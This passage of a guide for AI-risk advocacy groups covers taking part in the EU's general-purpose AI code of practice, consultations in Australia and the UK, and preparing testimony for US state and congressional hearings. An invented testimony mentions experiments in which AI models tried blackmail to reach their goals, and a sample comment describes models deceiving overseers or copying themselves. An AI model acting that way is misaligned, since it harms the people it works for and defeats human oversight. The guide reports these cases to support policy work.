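Developers could also refuse to sign, which gave them power that better meetings wouldn't have given anyone else. Meta's chief lobbyist threatened to refuse early in 2025, and Google cast doubt on its participation. A code without the largest developers would have embarrassed the Commission. One civil society representative thought the drafters were trying to give companies just enough to get their signatures. In the end Meta refused, while Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. The threat had limits, since developers who don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

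Civil society groups could threaten to leave too, but the drafters could finish without them. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others worried that taking part made a weak text look legitimate, but stayed because they thought it would get weaker if they left. For a risk group, staying was probably the better choice while the draft still covered loss of control and outside testing and companies were trying to loosen the requirements.

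### The 2025 guidelines and later consultations

In April 2025, after comments on the third draft had closed, the Commission opened a month-long public consultation on guidelines for general-purpose models. People who had missed the 2024 registration could comment, but on a different subject. The code describes what companies covered by the rules should do, while the guidelines explain which models and companies are covered, for instance when someone who modifies another developer's model takes on duties of their own.

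Volunteers could easily confuse the code with the guidelines. On an AI safety forum, one person posted a guide to the guidelines consultation and urged readers to be thorough. The post suggested asking whether training compute is a good measure of risk and whether modifying a smaller model could create hidden dangers, both of which were relevant to the guidelines. It also suggested commenting on which evaluations should count as reducing systemic risk, which was a question for the code. An answer on that point might still have reached the right people, since the AI Office was responsible for both documents, but it was less likely to change anything.

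The Commission published the guidelines on July 18, 2025, eight days after the code. They use 10^23 training operations as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose. Someone who modifies a model normally counts as its developer only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. When the Commission revises the guidelines, a safety group could reasonably object that a much smaller modification can remove a model's safeguards.

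The AI Office used a similar process for its next code, on marking and labeling AI-generated content. It again invited civil society groups and academic experts to apply, and the first workshops began on November 17, 2025. The European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025) describes the participants only by category, so it doesn't show how many risk groups attended. The subject, which includes deepfakes, isn't closely related to human extinction, but a small group might still have joined to get to know AI Office staff and learn the procedure before the GPAI code came up for review.

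Two advisory bodies offer a more continuous role. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, a Scientific Panel of 60 experts advises on general-purpose models, systemic risks and ways to evaluate them. The Commission also describes an Advisory Forum that includes members from civil society. Members of both serve two years. The panel suits a technical safety researcher better. Under the Act, it can also alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk.

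People can still challenge the code through complaints after its text is final. In February 2026 the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into whether the code lets developers avoid a duty in the Act to keep information on energy use up to date. The inquiry followed a complaint by a member of the European Parliament, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026). The Ombudswoman can't rewrite the code. But EU residents and organizations can also file complaints, and a risk group that found a similar mismatch between the code and the Act on safety testing could force the Commission to explain it.

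### What an outsider needs in order to take part

The 2024 call was open for less than four weeks in August, and an organization had to be in the Transparency Register to qualify. A group that expects to take part in a future code should therefore register now, then collect the documents that show whom it represents. If it has no office in the EU, it can look for a European partner or ask members with relevant publications to apply as individual experts. It makes sense for a group to apply for every working group relevant to its concerns. In 2024, a group worried about loss of control would have wanted the second, third and fourth.

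The group then needs someone who can drop other work when a draft appears. The dates may slip, as the third draft's did, so the group can't rely on the published timetable. It can prepare by agreeing on its priorities and deciding who may approve a response. One analyst can realistically aim for three or four well-argued changes in two weeks.

Comments have to fit the form. The first draft defined loss of control as "the inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI models". A safety group could have replied under Sub-Measure 6.1 with this invented answer:

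> "'Powerful autonomous' lets a developer decide that its chatbot is out of scope and skip the tests. Chatbots can run as agents once they have tools (6.3.3). Replace the definition with: 'Humans losing the ability to oversee, correct or shut down a general-purpose AI model, including because it deceives its overseers or copies itself.'"

That takes about 335 characters, even before the group splits it between the boxes for reasons and improvements. The final code defines the risk similarly, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

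The numbering of provisions changes from draft to draft, so the group should keep a table of where each one has moved. The group can then see within an hour or two of a new draft's release which of its requests the chairs accepted, and resubmit the rest under the right numbers.

The group should publish its responses too, because otherwise nobody outside the AI Office will see them. Publishing also lets other participants find allies without copying names off a screen. The group can send the same text to the national officials who deal with the AI Act, as Google and Microsoft did with theirs. Those officials aren't bound by the survey's deadline or 500-character limit, and their governments have a say in whether the code is good enough.

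## Coordinated volunteer submissions in Australia and the United Kingdom

When Australia's industry department opened its consultation on safe and responsible AI in June 2023, volunteers read the discussion paper and found almost nothing about catastrophic risk. One volunteer said it was disappointing that none of its 42 pages mentioned "the main thing people are talking about". The minister, Ed Husic, had dismissed fears of catastrophe as "darkly negative", according to Australians for AI Safety's *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*.

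Gradient Institute, a research organization outside the movement, also told the department that its approach didn't acknowledge the new dangers to public safety from "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones. By contrast, Digital Rights Watch's *Submission* (2023) urged officials to concentrate on harms AI was already causing rather than on "so-called existential threats".

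### How the volunteers produced their submissions

Good Ancestors coordinated the work with local AI safety and effective altruism groups. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. The organizers of AI Safety Melbourne wrote notes on each question in the discussion paper. Volunteers then met online and at workshops in Melbourne, Brisbane, Perth and elsewhere.

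The Melbourne workshop took two hours. After a short briefing, participants wrote their submissions. The organizers had prepared several example answers to each of the government's questions, and participants could paste in the one they agreed with most and then rewrite it. A beginner could easily finish in an afternoon, but anyone who skipped the rewriting was sending a form letter. Good Ancestors' *Safe and Responsible AI* describes the aim as helping people express their own beliefs, with evidence to draw on.

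When the department asked whether Australia should ban any AI applications completely, one participant's submission proposed a limit on the computing power used to train any AI system, which the government could adjust as safety research advanced. The participant also suggested permits for developing advanced AI and a commission to oversee the field. These proposals went much further than the volunteers' joint letter.

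Alexander Saeri, one of the organizers, reported in *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023) that about 50 people had attended a workshop by the time the letter came out in July. He reported that about 75 percent of them said they were likely to make a submission, and about 70 percent said they would have been unlikely to without the workshop. People tend to be optimistic when an event's organizers ask them this. Still, Saeri later counted more than 70 submissions from the community. If the 70 percent figure held for all of them, the campaign added about 50 submissions.

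The joint letter had a different purpose. Australians for AI Safety, a coalition with Sadler, the chief executive of Good Ancestors, as its spokesperson, addressed it to Husic and launched it with a website and a media release. The signatories asked the minister to do four things:

- recognize catastrophic and existential risks
- address them alongside the risks that were already familiar
- work with other countries on governance
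- support research into AI safety

The release quoted a professor of AI on transparency and a community organizer who said she wasn't sure whether AI was an existential risk but wanted "common-sense mitigations just in case". The Guardian mentioned the campaign, and ABC radio interviewed Sadler. One person involved said the letter had also given them a way to start conversations with government advisers who focused less on safety.

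### How many submissions raised catastrophic risk

The department published 447 of the 510 submissions it received. Aaronson and Moreno classified 161 of the published submissions, or 36 percent, as coming from individuals. They suggest that public anger over Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, may have made people more willing to write. A royal commission reported on the scandal while the consultation was open.

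The Australian Government's *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024) gives a much lower figure for individuals, about 20 percent. The unpublished submissions can't explain the difference, since 161 individual submissions would still be 32 percent of all 510. Officials may have counted some people who wrote alone, such as academics, in other categories.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the submissions that raised catastrophic risk. Officials wrote that "many" submissions discussed systemic risks, a category that included dangerous frontier models, but gave no number. If all of the 70 or so community submissions raised catastrophic risk, they would make up about one in seven of the total. The true share is probably higher, because groups such as Gradient Institute wrote about frontier models independently.

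The volunteers' share was much larger among individuals. If they all wrote as individuals and allowed publication, they sent over 40 percent of the 161 individual submissions that Aaronson and Moreno counted. Using the government's lower figure, their share could be around two thirds. This matters when using these submissions to gauge public opinion, because one small community may have sent about half of them.

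Noetel, Saeri and Graham (2024), in *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*, offer better evidence of public opinion. In early 2024 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,141 Australians. Four fifths agreed that preventing catastrophic risks from advanced AI should be a global priority on par with pandemics and nuclear war, and two thirds said they would support a six-month pause. Saeri had helped run the campaign, so a skeptical official might want to check the questions, but the sample wasn't made up of workshop attendees.

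### From "a Mars colony" to mandatory guardrails

Officials weren't receptive at first. Saeri recalls that a senior adviser at the department's town hall in August 2023 compared regulating advanced AI to the Wright brothers planning rules for a colony on Mars. Another prominent speaker likened AI to a kitchen knife, which people can use for good or harm.

Three months later Australia signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged serious risks from frontier AI. Saeri said he would "like to think" the submissions and the letter had contributed. They may have made it easier for officials to agree, but the EU and 27 other countries, including the United States and China, also signed, so Australia would have needed a strong reason to refuse.

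In its interim response of January 2024, the government conceded that existing rules didn't sufficiently address the risks of frontier models. It said it would consider mandatory guardrails (binding safety requirements) for high-risk uses of AI and specific obligations for frontier models. It also referred to "substantial risks to humanity from frontier AI" in a passage about the Bletchley Declaration. The volunteers had asked for such recognition, but the wording suggests that the Bletchley summit influenced the government more than they did.

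Some of the volunteers' more radical requests fared worse. When officials summarized the proposals, they mentioned licensing for high-risk AI development. But their examples of suggested bans were behavioral manipulation, social scoring and real-time facial recognition. They left out a limit on training, although at least one person had requested one in response to the department's question.

The department followed up in September 2024 with a paper proposing ten mandatory guardrails. Good Ancestors' *Mandatory Guardrails* calls the new paper a substantial advance on the first, because officials now discussed catastrophic harm, weapons and loss of control. Good Ancestors supported the general direction but objected that a single set of guardrails for every AI system and company would regulate some too much and others too little.

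This time the department gave people only 29 days to comment, compared with 64 in 2023. Good Ancestors said it didn't have time to coordinate the views of Australians for AI Safety. Volunteers did hold a workshop in Sydney, but only four days before the deadline. The department received over 300 submissions.

### The Senate inquiry and the AI Safety Institute

While the department worked on guardrails, a Senate committee held an inquiry into the adoption of AI. Australians for AI Safety and Good Ancestors made submissions, numbered 96 and 105 (Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1*). Good Ancestors mainly proposed a national AI safety institute that would test advanced models, promote research and work with similar bodies abroad. It also wanted the government to require safety screening of synthetic DNA, so that people couldn't easily order the ingredients of a dangerous virus (Good Ancestors'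 *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*).

In his testimony on August 16, 2024, Sadler told senators that Australia needed a separate institute on the British model because the existing National AI Centre promoted the use of AI, which competed with safety. In November the committee reported that AI could cause "catastrophic harm" and called for economy-wide laws on high-risk uses, according to Muscat (2024), in *Parliamentary inquiry finds AI could threaten public safety*. Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, quoted Sadler's argument and recommended that the government fund a safety center in the next budget. This clearly links the testimony to a recommendation, although the recommendation was one independent senator's addition to the report.

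The Australian government announced an AI Safety Institute on November 25, 2025. In Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), Sadler said "this wouldn't have happened without sustained effort" from the people who signed letters, made submissions and contacted legislators. At a press conference (Ayres, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute*, 2025), the industry minister and his assistant minister both said instead that they were delivering on a commitment Australia made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024.

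Australia made its commitment three months before Sadler testified, so the testimony can't have caused it, which supports the ministers on that point. The 2023 submissions could have caused it, since Good Ancestors had already asked for an Australian lab to assess AI models. But by the time of the Seoul summit, Britain and the United States had set up their own institutes, and Australia had reason to join them.

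Sadler's claim is more plausible for the period after Seoul. The government took 18 months to announce the institute, and governments sometimes let summit promises lapse. The activists kept asking for it during that time, including in a March 2025 letter from hundreds of experts, public figures and other citizens. The Business Council of Australia and Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, also wanted an institute. According to its own funding appeal, Good Ancestors had about ten times as many meetings with elected officials as in the year before, and officials sometimes said they had heard similar ideas elsewhere. Good Ancestors takes these remarks as a sign that its public campaigning reached the officials, but they could equally mean that many people had the same idea.

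The activists' other main request failed. In December 2025 the government published a National AI Plan that relies on existing laws, and it confirmed that approach when it responded to the Senate committee on April 1, 2026, more than 16 months after the committee's final report. According to Australian Government (2026), the institute receives A$29.8 million over four years and "will not be a regulator". Britain's institute has a budget of £66 million a year.

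| Request | What followed | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|
| Recognize catastrophic risk | Mentioned in January 2024; discussed at more length in September 2024 | The Bletchley summit; other submissions |
| Create an AI safety institute | Announced in November 2025 with a modest budget | The Seoul commitment; business support |
| Mandatory guardrails | Proposed in 2024; no dedicated law in the 2026 response | Many groups had asked for them |
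| Screen synthetic DNA | No commitment in the 2026 response | – |

In 2026, officials grouped their replies by theme and gave a single answer to 12 recommendations about safety and regulation. Two of these were Pocock's, one for a guardrails law and one for a safety center. The government didn't say which recommendations it accepted, so readers have to infer that Pocock got the center but not the law.

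Hunter Jay, a software engineer who had sent the inquiry a short submission, criticized the government's response in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report*. He welcomed the institute, which he had also recommended, but said officials had ignored both the misuse of powerful models and loss of control. He was too harsh about misuse, since the government's response mentions national security work and a group of agencies that deals with synthetic biology and AI. His complaint about loss of control was fairer, though the institute may yet do more on it, since its own technical specialists now monitor frontier models.

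### PauseAI and the British growth lab

In October 2025 the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for evidence on an "AI Growth Lab". The lab would be a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under supervision while the government relaxes some rules. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) describes it as a way to deploy AI products that current regulation hinders.

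DSIT also asked which protections should be "red lines" that the lab could not relax, which gave people who want stricter rules an opportunity, though not an obvious one. A post on a PauseAI forum, *Respond to the UK government's 'AI growth lab' regulatory sandbox consultation*, suggested that a small team of members use that question to call for safety measures relevant to existential risk, partly in the hope of making such conversations seem normal to British policymakers. A team could have proposed, for example, that the lab never waive a duty to report serious incidents.

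PauseAI doesn't appear to have published a response, and it isn't clear whether the team sent one. The post gave volunteers a deadline of January 2, 2026, five days earlier than the January 7 deadline on DSIT's page, as updated on December 18.

Responsible AI UK (2026), a research network, prepared a joint response. It asked the lead researchers on all the projects it funded for contributions, combined these into one document and published it. PauseAI could use the same method to draw on the knowledge of volunteers, such as a nurse or a programmer, without asking each of them to write a full submission.

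British officials have disclosed little of what they learned from the responses. In May 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the department would publish a response to the call for evidence. The minister did not say in the reply, recorded in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister described the call as "asking innovators and regulators", although DSIT had also invited responses from anyone the lab would affect. The government plans to legislate for the lab in its Regulating for Growth Bill, which should give volunteers another chance to comment because House of Commons committees examining government bills usually accept written evidence.

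### Evidence to British parliamentary committees

British select committees have reached different conclusions about extinction risk. In January 2023, two Oxford researchers warned the House of Commons science and technology committee about superhuman AI. The committee's interim report that August included an "existential challenge" among the twelve challenges of AI governance. In February 2024, the House of Lords communications committee judged an existential catastrophe highly unlikely within a decade, though it wanted the government to keep monitoring the risk.

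Neither report shows that a campaign group changed a committee's mind, since both committees also heard from academics and companies. Committees give each published submission a reference number and use these numbers in their reports' footnotes, so a group can check whether a committee cited its evidence. As in US rulemaking, a citation doesn't prove that the submission influenced the committee.

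### Openness, replies and volunteer time

Both countries let ordinary people respond, but Australians could see much more of what happened next. The Australian department published most submissions and issued a reply less than six months after the 2023 consultation closed. Five months after the growth lab call closed, the British minister still wouldn't say whether there would be a reply. The Australian consultation covered AI policy as a whole and the British call covered a single scheme, so the comparison doesn't prove that Britain is generally less open. Australia looks worse on parliamentary inquiries, with a 16-month wait for an answer compared with the British convention of about two months.

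Neither group of volunteers recorded its hours. If each of the 70 Australians spent four hours on the workshop and the writing, the total was 280 hours, not counting the organizers' time. Four PauseAI members who each spent 15 hours on a joint response would have spent 60 hours in total. The choice between many short comments and one joint brief also depends on what a group wants besides policy changes. The Australian effort, for example, produced dozens of people who had written to their government once and could do it again.

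However, those people were hard to mobilize in 29 days, and a small team that already had a draft would have handled the 2024 deadline better. The British call was open for 11 weeks, two weeks longer than Australia's in 2023. PauseAI would have had time to hold workshops and combine the results into one response.

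## How a legislative hearing works and how to prepare testimony

At a US state hearing on a bill, most speakers get between a few seconds and three minutes, so a group has to do much of its work before the hearing starts.

### From the notice to the vote

Once a legislator introduces a bill, the chamber sends it to a committee, whose chair decides when to hear it. The legislature's website shows the bill's text, its committee and any hearing date. Colorado's constitution requires a hearing for every bill, according to *Public Participation in Legislative Process* (Burger, 2026), a memo from the state's nonpartisan legislative staff. In many other states, a chair who dislikes a bill can leave it off the agenda.

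A group may have only a few days' notice of a hearing. In California, a bill normally has to be in print for 30 days before a committee hears it, but one State Assembly committee's published rules allow as little as four days' notice of a bill's first committee hearing and two days' notice of a later one. Another Assembly committee wants letters of support or opposition by 5 p.m. on the Wednesday before the hearing. If a Tuesday hearing first appears on the calendar the Friday before, that deadline has already passed. A group should therefore send its letter as soon as it knows which committee has the bill.

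Committee staff use the letters when they write an analysis of the bill for members. The second committee's staff may list a group's position only if its letter clearly says "support" or "opposition". If a group writes "support if amended", staff may consider its suggestions but won't list its position. A small group that likes most of a bill may therefore do better to support it outright and propose its amendment separately. A group whose support the sponsor badly needs might withhold it until the bill is amended.

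Groups should also talk to committee members beforehand. Indivisible, a progressive campaign network, warns that even compelling testimony won't have the desired impact if members haven't heard from the group before the bill comes up. The sponsor's office usually picks the main supporting witnesses, so a group that wants to provide one should ask early. Opponents should check the registration rules with committee staff. Sabalow and Poschman (2025) describe a California hearing where the chair refused to give a bill's main opponents their two minutes each because they hadn't registered in advance. The opponents said they couldn't find any such rule online.

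Signing up to testify is simple, but people can easily pick the wrong bill. The Washington Library Association's *How to Track and Support (or oppose) washington legislation* reminds readers to check both the bill and the position they have selected, and to sign up separately for each bill on the agenda. The text may also change after they sign up, so the Washington State Legislature's *How to testify at a committee meeting* advises witnesses to look for proposed amendments and substitute bills. Otherwise, a witness may spend two minutes criticizing a section that the sponsor has already deleted.

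At the hearing, the sponsor normally speaks first, followed by supporters and opponents. Members can ask witnesses questions. Some members come and go, often because they have to present their own bills in other committees. The committee then considers amendments and votes. In Colorado it can recommend the bill to the full chamber, send it to another committee or postpone it indefinitely, which kills it. In Washington the vote usually comes at a later meeting, so witnesses have time to send members more information.

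Some hearings aren't about a bill. In February 2024, a California committee held an informational hearing on AI, with invited panels and public comment at the end. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said that members would not discuss any specific bills, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). At such a hearing, a group can explain a problem and suggest ways to deal with it, but members have no bill to vote on.

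### Who may speak in four states

| State | Who may speak | Usual time | Remote testimony | Written testimony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, bill hearings | Two lead witnesses per side; others give only name, organization and position | About 2 minutes per lead witness | No, since 2023 | Letters through an online portal |
| Colorado, bill hearings | Anyone who registers, if time allows | Under 3 minutes | Yes, generally only from within the state | Until the committee acts on the bill |
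| Washington, bill hearings | Anyone who signs in at least an hour before, if time allows | Often 1 to 2 minutes | Yes | Until 24 hours after the meeting starts |
| New York, hearings on a subject | Often only invited witnesses | 5 minutes at a 2026 AI hearing | Not offered in that hearing's notice | Invited witnesses bring copies; anyone may file for budget hearings |

California distinguishes most sharply between lead witnesses and everyone else. The chair read out the limits on testimony at a March 2026 hearing, recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2026). Sabalow and Poschman saw Albert Titman Sr., a Native American from the Sacramento area who didn't know the limits, try to explain his objection to a cannabis tax bill during the period for stating only names and positions. The chair told him to wrap up, and security ushered him away from the microphone.

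People who expect to speak can lose their turn. Landon Morrison, who is recovering from addiction, left home at 4 a.m. and drove six hours to support a bill on treatment centers. He had spent hours rehearsing a two-minute speech, but earlier speakers on his side ran long, and the chair ended that side's testimony after five minutes, before his turn came. Groups that support the same bill should agree on who will speak and for how long, then rehearse with a timer.

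Colorado is much more open and lets people testify in person, over Zoom or in writing. Staff include the written testimony in a meeting summary on the legislature's website, but comments sent to individual legislators don't become part of the public record. A national group that wants its expert to testify over Zoom from another state needs the chair's permission, so it may be easier to find someone qualified in Colorado. The Colorado General Assembly's *Official Senate Committee Remote Testimony Regulations* also let the chair limit the total time for testimony.

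Washington State lets anyone testify, but not everyone who signs up gets a turn. House committees heard from 76 percent of the 11,768 people who signed up to speak in the 2025 session, according to the Camas-Washougal Post-Record's *Remote participation now firmly embedded in WA Legislature*. There were also 585,378 sign-ins from people who registered a position without asking to speak. Members and staff can see those positions, but staff leave them out of the bill report's testimony summary, according to a Washington State Legislature leaflet, so a supporter with something specific to say should also submit a short written statement.

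In New York, committees usually vote on bills without taking testimony and hold separate hearings on broad subjects. The New York State Senate's *Public Hearing* (2026), the notice for a January hearing on high-risk uses of AI, limited oral testimony to invited witnesses. The Senate also asked anyone who wanted to testify to return a reply form, so a group without an invitation had good reason to send the form and call the staff member named in the notice. The hearing covered audits and the risks of large language models, and a risk group could have offered a witness on either. The Legislature was still holding invitation-only hearings in November, according to the New York State Legislature's *Public Hearing Calendar* (2026). Budget hearings are an exception, since anyone can file written testimony and people can ask to speak, according to the New York State Senate's *2026 Joint Legislative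 Budget Hearing Witness Request*.

### Testifying in Congress

The chair of a congressional committee has the final say over most invitations to testify. The minority party can call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. A group that wants to testify should therefore approach members of both parties and their committee staff.

Groups that aren't invited to testify can ask a committee member to put a statement in the record. In September 2025 a House subcommittee heard four witnesses on whether federal law should override state AI laws. The transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), lists letters that members submitted from a California privacy agency, a civil rights coalition and several advocacy groups. The chair also sent written questions to three of the four witnesses, so an invited witness can expect more work after the hearing.

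An invited witness can sometimes influence what members talk about. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that in June 2025, members of the House committee on China picked up one witness's warning about superintelligence in their own questions. One of them, Raja Krishnamoorthi, also mentioned an AI safety bill, but he was already working on it, so the testimony did not prompt it.

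### Whom Congress hears from

The largest study of congressional witnesses is *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You. They collected records of 74,082 committee hearings between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses. About 25 percent of the witnesses they could classify were agency officials, 17 percent came from business, 8 percent from think tanks and universities, and 8 percent from nonprofits. Fewer than 3 percent were citizens who didn't represent an organization.

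Committees invited researchers and officials at higher rates when they were exploring a subject without a bill, and turned more to unions, trade associations and membership groups for hearings on a specific bill. Ban and colleagues argue that committees use exploratory hearings to learn about policy, and hearings on a bill to judge its likely effects and build a case for it. An AI risk group could therefore offer a technical researcher while a committee is still exploring the subject. Once there is a bill, the group might do better to help an engineers' association or a union get invited.

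Ban and colleagues also counted words associated with analysis in House testimony. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of them, while unaffiliated citizens and religious representatives used the lowest. In testimony of average length (1,923 words), an official would use about 32 more of these words than an unaffiliated citizen. That difference is small, and word counts don't measure whether witnesses were right.

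*Greening the Congressional Record* found that environmental organizations had gained more access to hearings than other kinds of groups, and attributed this to their scientific expertise and perceived legitimacy. AI risk groups with research staff may have a similar advantage over groups that only campaign.

It is harder to show that testimony changes laws. In *Advocacy, Information, and Policy Innovation* (2014), a chapter of a book on Congress, the sociologist Paul Burstein reports that advocacy covered in print had almost no effect on policy change. He suggests that information given at hearings might matter more, because legislators have asked for it.

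### What state legislators say persuades them

In 2012 researchers telephoned a random sample of state and territorial legislators and asked how testimony influenced their decisions. *Hearing from all sides* (Moreland-Russell, Barbero and colleagues, 2015) reports that 81 percent of the 862 who took part described it as at least somewhat influential, though for some this depended on factors such as whether they had already made up their minds. Only 6 percent said testimony changed their votes.

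Neither figure is very reliable. Legislators may like to appear open-minded, which would make the 81 percent too high. The question was also open-ended, so a legislator whose vote had changed might not have thought to mention it. More often, legislators said testimony made them aware of an issue or helped them reach a decision. Some went on to do more research or amend a bill.

Legislators mentioned the speaker more often than the content or delivery of the testimony. They wanted a credible speaker who knew the subject, and fewer mentioned personal stories. But former legislators interviewed for *Communicating Program Outcomes to Encourage Policymaker Support for Evidence-Based State Tobacco Control* said the most effective messages came in person from people harmed by tobacco, especially survivors from the legislators' own districts.

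The two findings may differ because tobacco has so many identifiable victims. The catastrophe that AI risk activists warn about hasn't happened, so there are no survivors to testify. The activists' best witness is probably a constituent with relevant experience, such as an engineer who tests AI systems and lives in a committee member's district.

### Whether the number of speakers or sign-ins matters

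*Participation and argument in legislative debate on statewide smoking restrictions* (Apollonio, Lopipero and Bero, 2007) compared hearings in six states. Utah, which passed the strongest law, had 65 outside participants, and Louisiana, which passed the weakest, had three. But Florida had more participants than South Dakota and passed a weaker law. Six states are too few to show that speakers strengthened the laws, and a serious proposal may attract more speakers because people think it could pass.

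For online sign-ins, the best figures come from New Hampshire. Citizens Count's *Want to influence votes in the NH House?* compares more than 170,000 sign-ins at 963 House hearings in 2025 with what the committees recommended. Committees agreed with the majority of sign-ins 49 percent of the time. The figures below leave out tied votes and hearings where the sign-ins were evenly split:

| People signing in | Hearings | Committee agreed with the majority |
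|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 229 | 72% |
| 10–99 | 424 | 50% |
| 100–999 | 233 | 38% |
| 1,000 or more | 26 | 27% |

The extra sign-ins probably didn't alienate legislators. Republicans generally controlled the committees by a seat or two, while a majority of sign-ins supported 81 percent of Democrats' bills but only 44 percent of Republicans'. The largest responses were mostly on subjects like abortion and vaccines, where members had probably already made up their minds. A handful of sign-ins on an obscure AI bill could be more useful than thousands on a famous one, though committees may simply have agreed with the people signing in more often on uncontroversial bills.

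A large count can still help legislators who already oppose a bill. In 2025, Republicans in Washington State urged people to sign in against a proposal to let property taxes grow faster. At one Senate hearing, 42,865 of the 45,174 people who registered only a position opposed it. Legislators later dropped the idea from the House bill, but the proposal's supporters had reason to worry even without the count, because voters had approved the existing limit.

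### The decisions before the hearing

*Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller, 2022) uses records from Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where organized interests must disclose which bills they support or oppose. These positions predicted what happened to bills, especially when groups opposed a bill. Lobbying didn't appear to win committee members' votes, but it strongly predicted which bills made it onto the agenda. A group that supports a bill should therefore first try to persuade the chair to schedule it.

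California's records also suggest that legislators make many of their decisions out of public view. Of the 2,403 bills that died in the 2023–24 session, only 25 failed because a majority voted no in committee or on the floor. One Republican legislator told Sabalow and Poschman that hearings were "all theater" and that he had stopped bringing witnesses. He belongs to a small minority party, so his witnesses had unusually poor odds. But lobbyist Jennifer Fearing also advises advocates to meet legislators in their districts, because a minute of testimony can't replace the relationship they can build there.

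The evidence on state hearings is thin. *CHORUS* (Hall, Basseches and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers have lacked a comprehensive dataset of interest groups' positions in state legislatures. Studies of hearing transcripts also miss private conversations, as *Evidence and argument in policymaking*, another study of smoking laws, acknowledges. None of the studies described here compares similar bills with and without a good witness. The case for testifying therefore rests mostly on legislators' accounts and on how easy it is, at least for people who live nearby or can use Zoom.

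### A two-minute testimony on an invented bill

In this invented example, House Bill 100 would require companies to have outside experts test their largest AI models before public release. Ana Reyes, an engineer who belongs to a volunteer group, is a lead witness. Her testimony is about 240 words, which takes roughly 1 minute 50 seconds to read aloud at 130 words a minute.

| Time | Purpose | Text |
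|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:15 | Who she is and her position | "Chair and members, I'm Ana Reyes, a software engineer from Lakeside. I test AI systems for a living, and I'm speaking for a local volunteer group. We support House Bill 100." |
| 0:15–0:35 | What the bill does | "The bill would require companies to have outside experts test their largest AI models before public release. They'd check for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Without the bill, a company can decide how hard to look and what to tell you." |
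| 0:35–1:10 | Evidence | "In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published experiments on models from all the major developers. In some of the experiments, the models tried blackmail to reach their goals. These were tests, so nobody got hurt. But the public learned this about the other companies' models because a competitor went looking. In my job I regularly find serious faults that good engineers missed in their own work. AI developers need that kind of check too." |
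| 1:10–1:40 | One amendment | "I'd like to suggest one change. Section 4 requires the tests before 'public release', but a company could use a new model internally for months before that. If the model can break into computer systems, it could do damage as soon as employees start giving it work. Please add 'or internal use, other than testing' after 'public release'. Your staff have the wording." |
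| 1:40–1:52 | The request | "Our group thinks advanced AI could escape human control, and this bill won't solve that. It would help you find dangerous models sooner. Please vote yes." |

Reyes gives her job and town first because legislators care who is speaking. As in a written comment, she states the group's larger fear in one sentence and spends most of her time on things the committee can change.

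She also states the limits of the evidence. If she had told the committee that AI models were blackmailing people, a member could have pointed out that the blackmail happened in experiments, and the others might have stopped trusting her. One legislator in the 2012 survey said, "It doesn't take long to sort out the liars."

Reyes should be ready to shorten her testimony. Colorado and Washington ask witnesses not to repeat earlier speakers, so if someone has already described the experiments, she can skip them and give an example from her own work. If the chair gives her only 30 seconds, she should give only her name, her position and the amendment. Other members of her group should prepare one sentence with just their name, organization and position, and submit their arguments in writing.

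The committee may ask Reyes harder questions than she expects. A member might argue, as the House subcommittee's chair, Darrell Issa, did in September 2025, that state AI laws create a confusing patchwork for companies. Reyes could concede the reasonable part of the objection and offer a way to reduce the burden: "One strong national law would be simpler, and if Congress passes one, you can revisit this bill. Until then, you could accept test reports that companies have already prepared for someone else. Several big developers have signed a European code that generally calls for outside testing."

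Another member might ask whether AI has ever caused a catastrophe like the one her group fears. She should answer directly: "No. The evidence so far comes from experiments, and researchers disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. That's a reason to test the models before people rely on them." If she listed smaller AI accidents instead, she would seem to be avoiding the question.

If someone asks Reyes what the tests would cost and she doesn't know, she should say so and offer to send an answer. Burger advises witnesses who promise an answer to send it promptly. In Washington, Reyes could add the figure to her written testimony until 24 hours after the meeting starts. After that, she could still email it to the committee's members before they vote.

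## AI risk witnesses at state hearings from 2024 to 2026

AI risk groups have testified on bills about catastrophic harm from AI in at least three states: California, Michigan and Illinois. In California, the same senator carried two of these bills a year apart, and many of the same witnesses testified on both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in 2025.

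### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to regulate AI models that cost at least $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test whether these models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, and to reduce any serious risk they found. Developers would also have needed a way to shut a model down completely, and the state attorney general could have sued those that broke the rules.

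In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that promotes it and often helps write it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the CAIS Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, an economic policy group. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also listed tech companies and labor organizations as supporters. When that committee passed the bill in April 2024, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, called its requirements confusing and infeasible and argued that the federal government should handle the subject.

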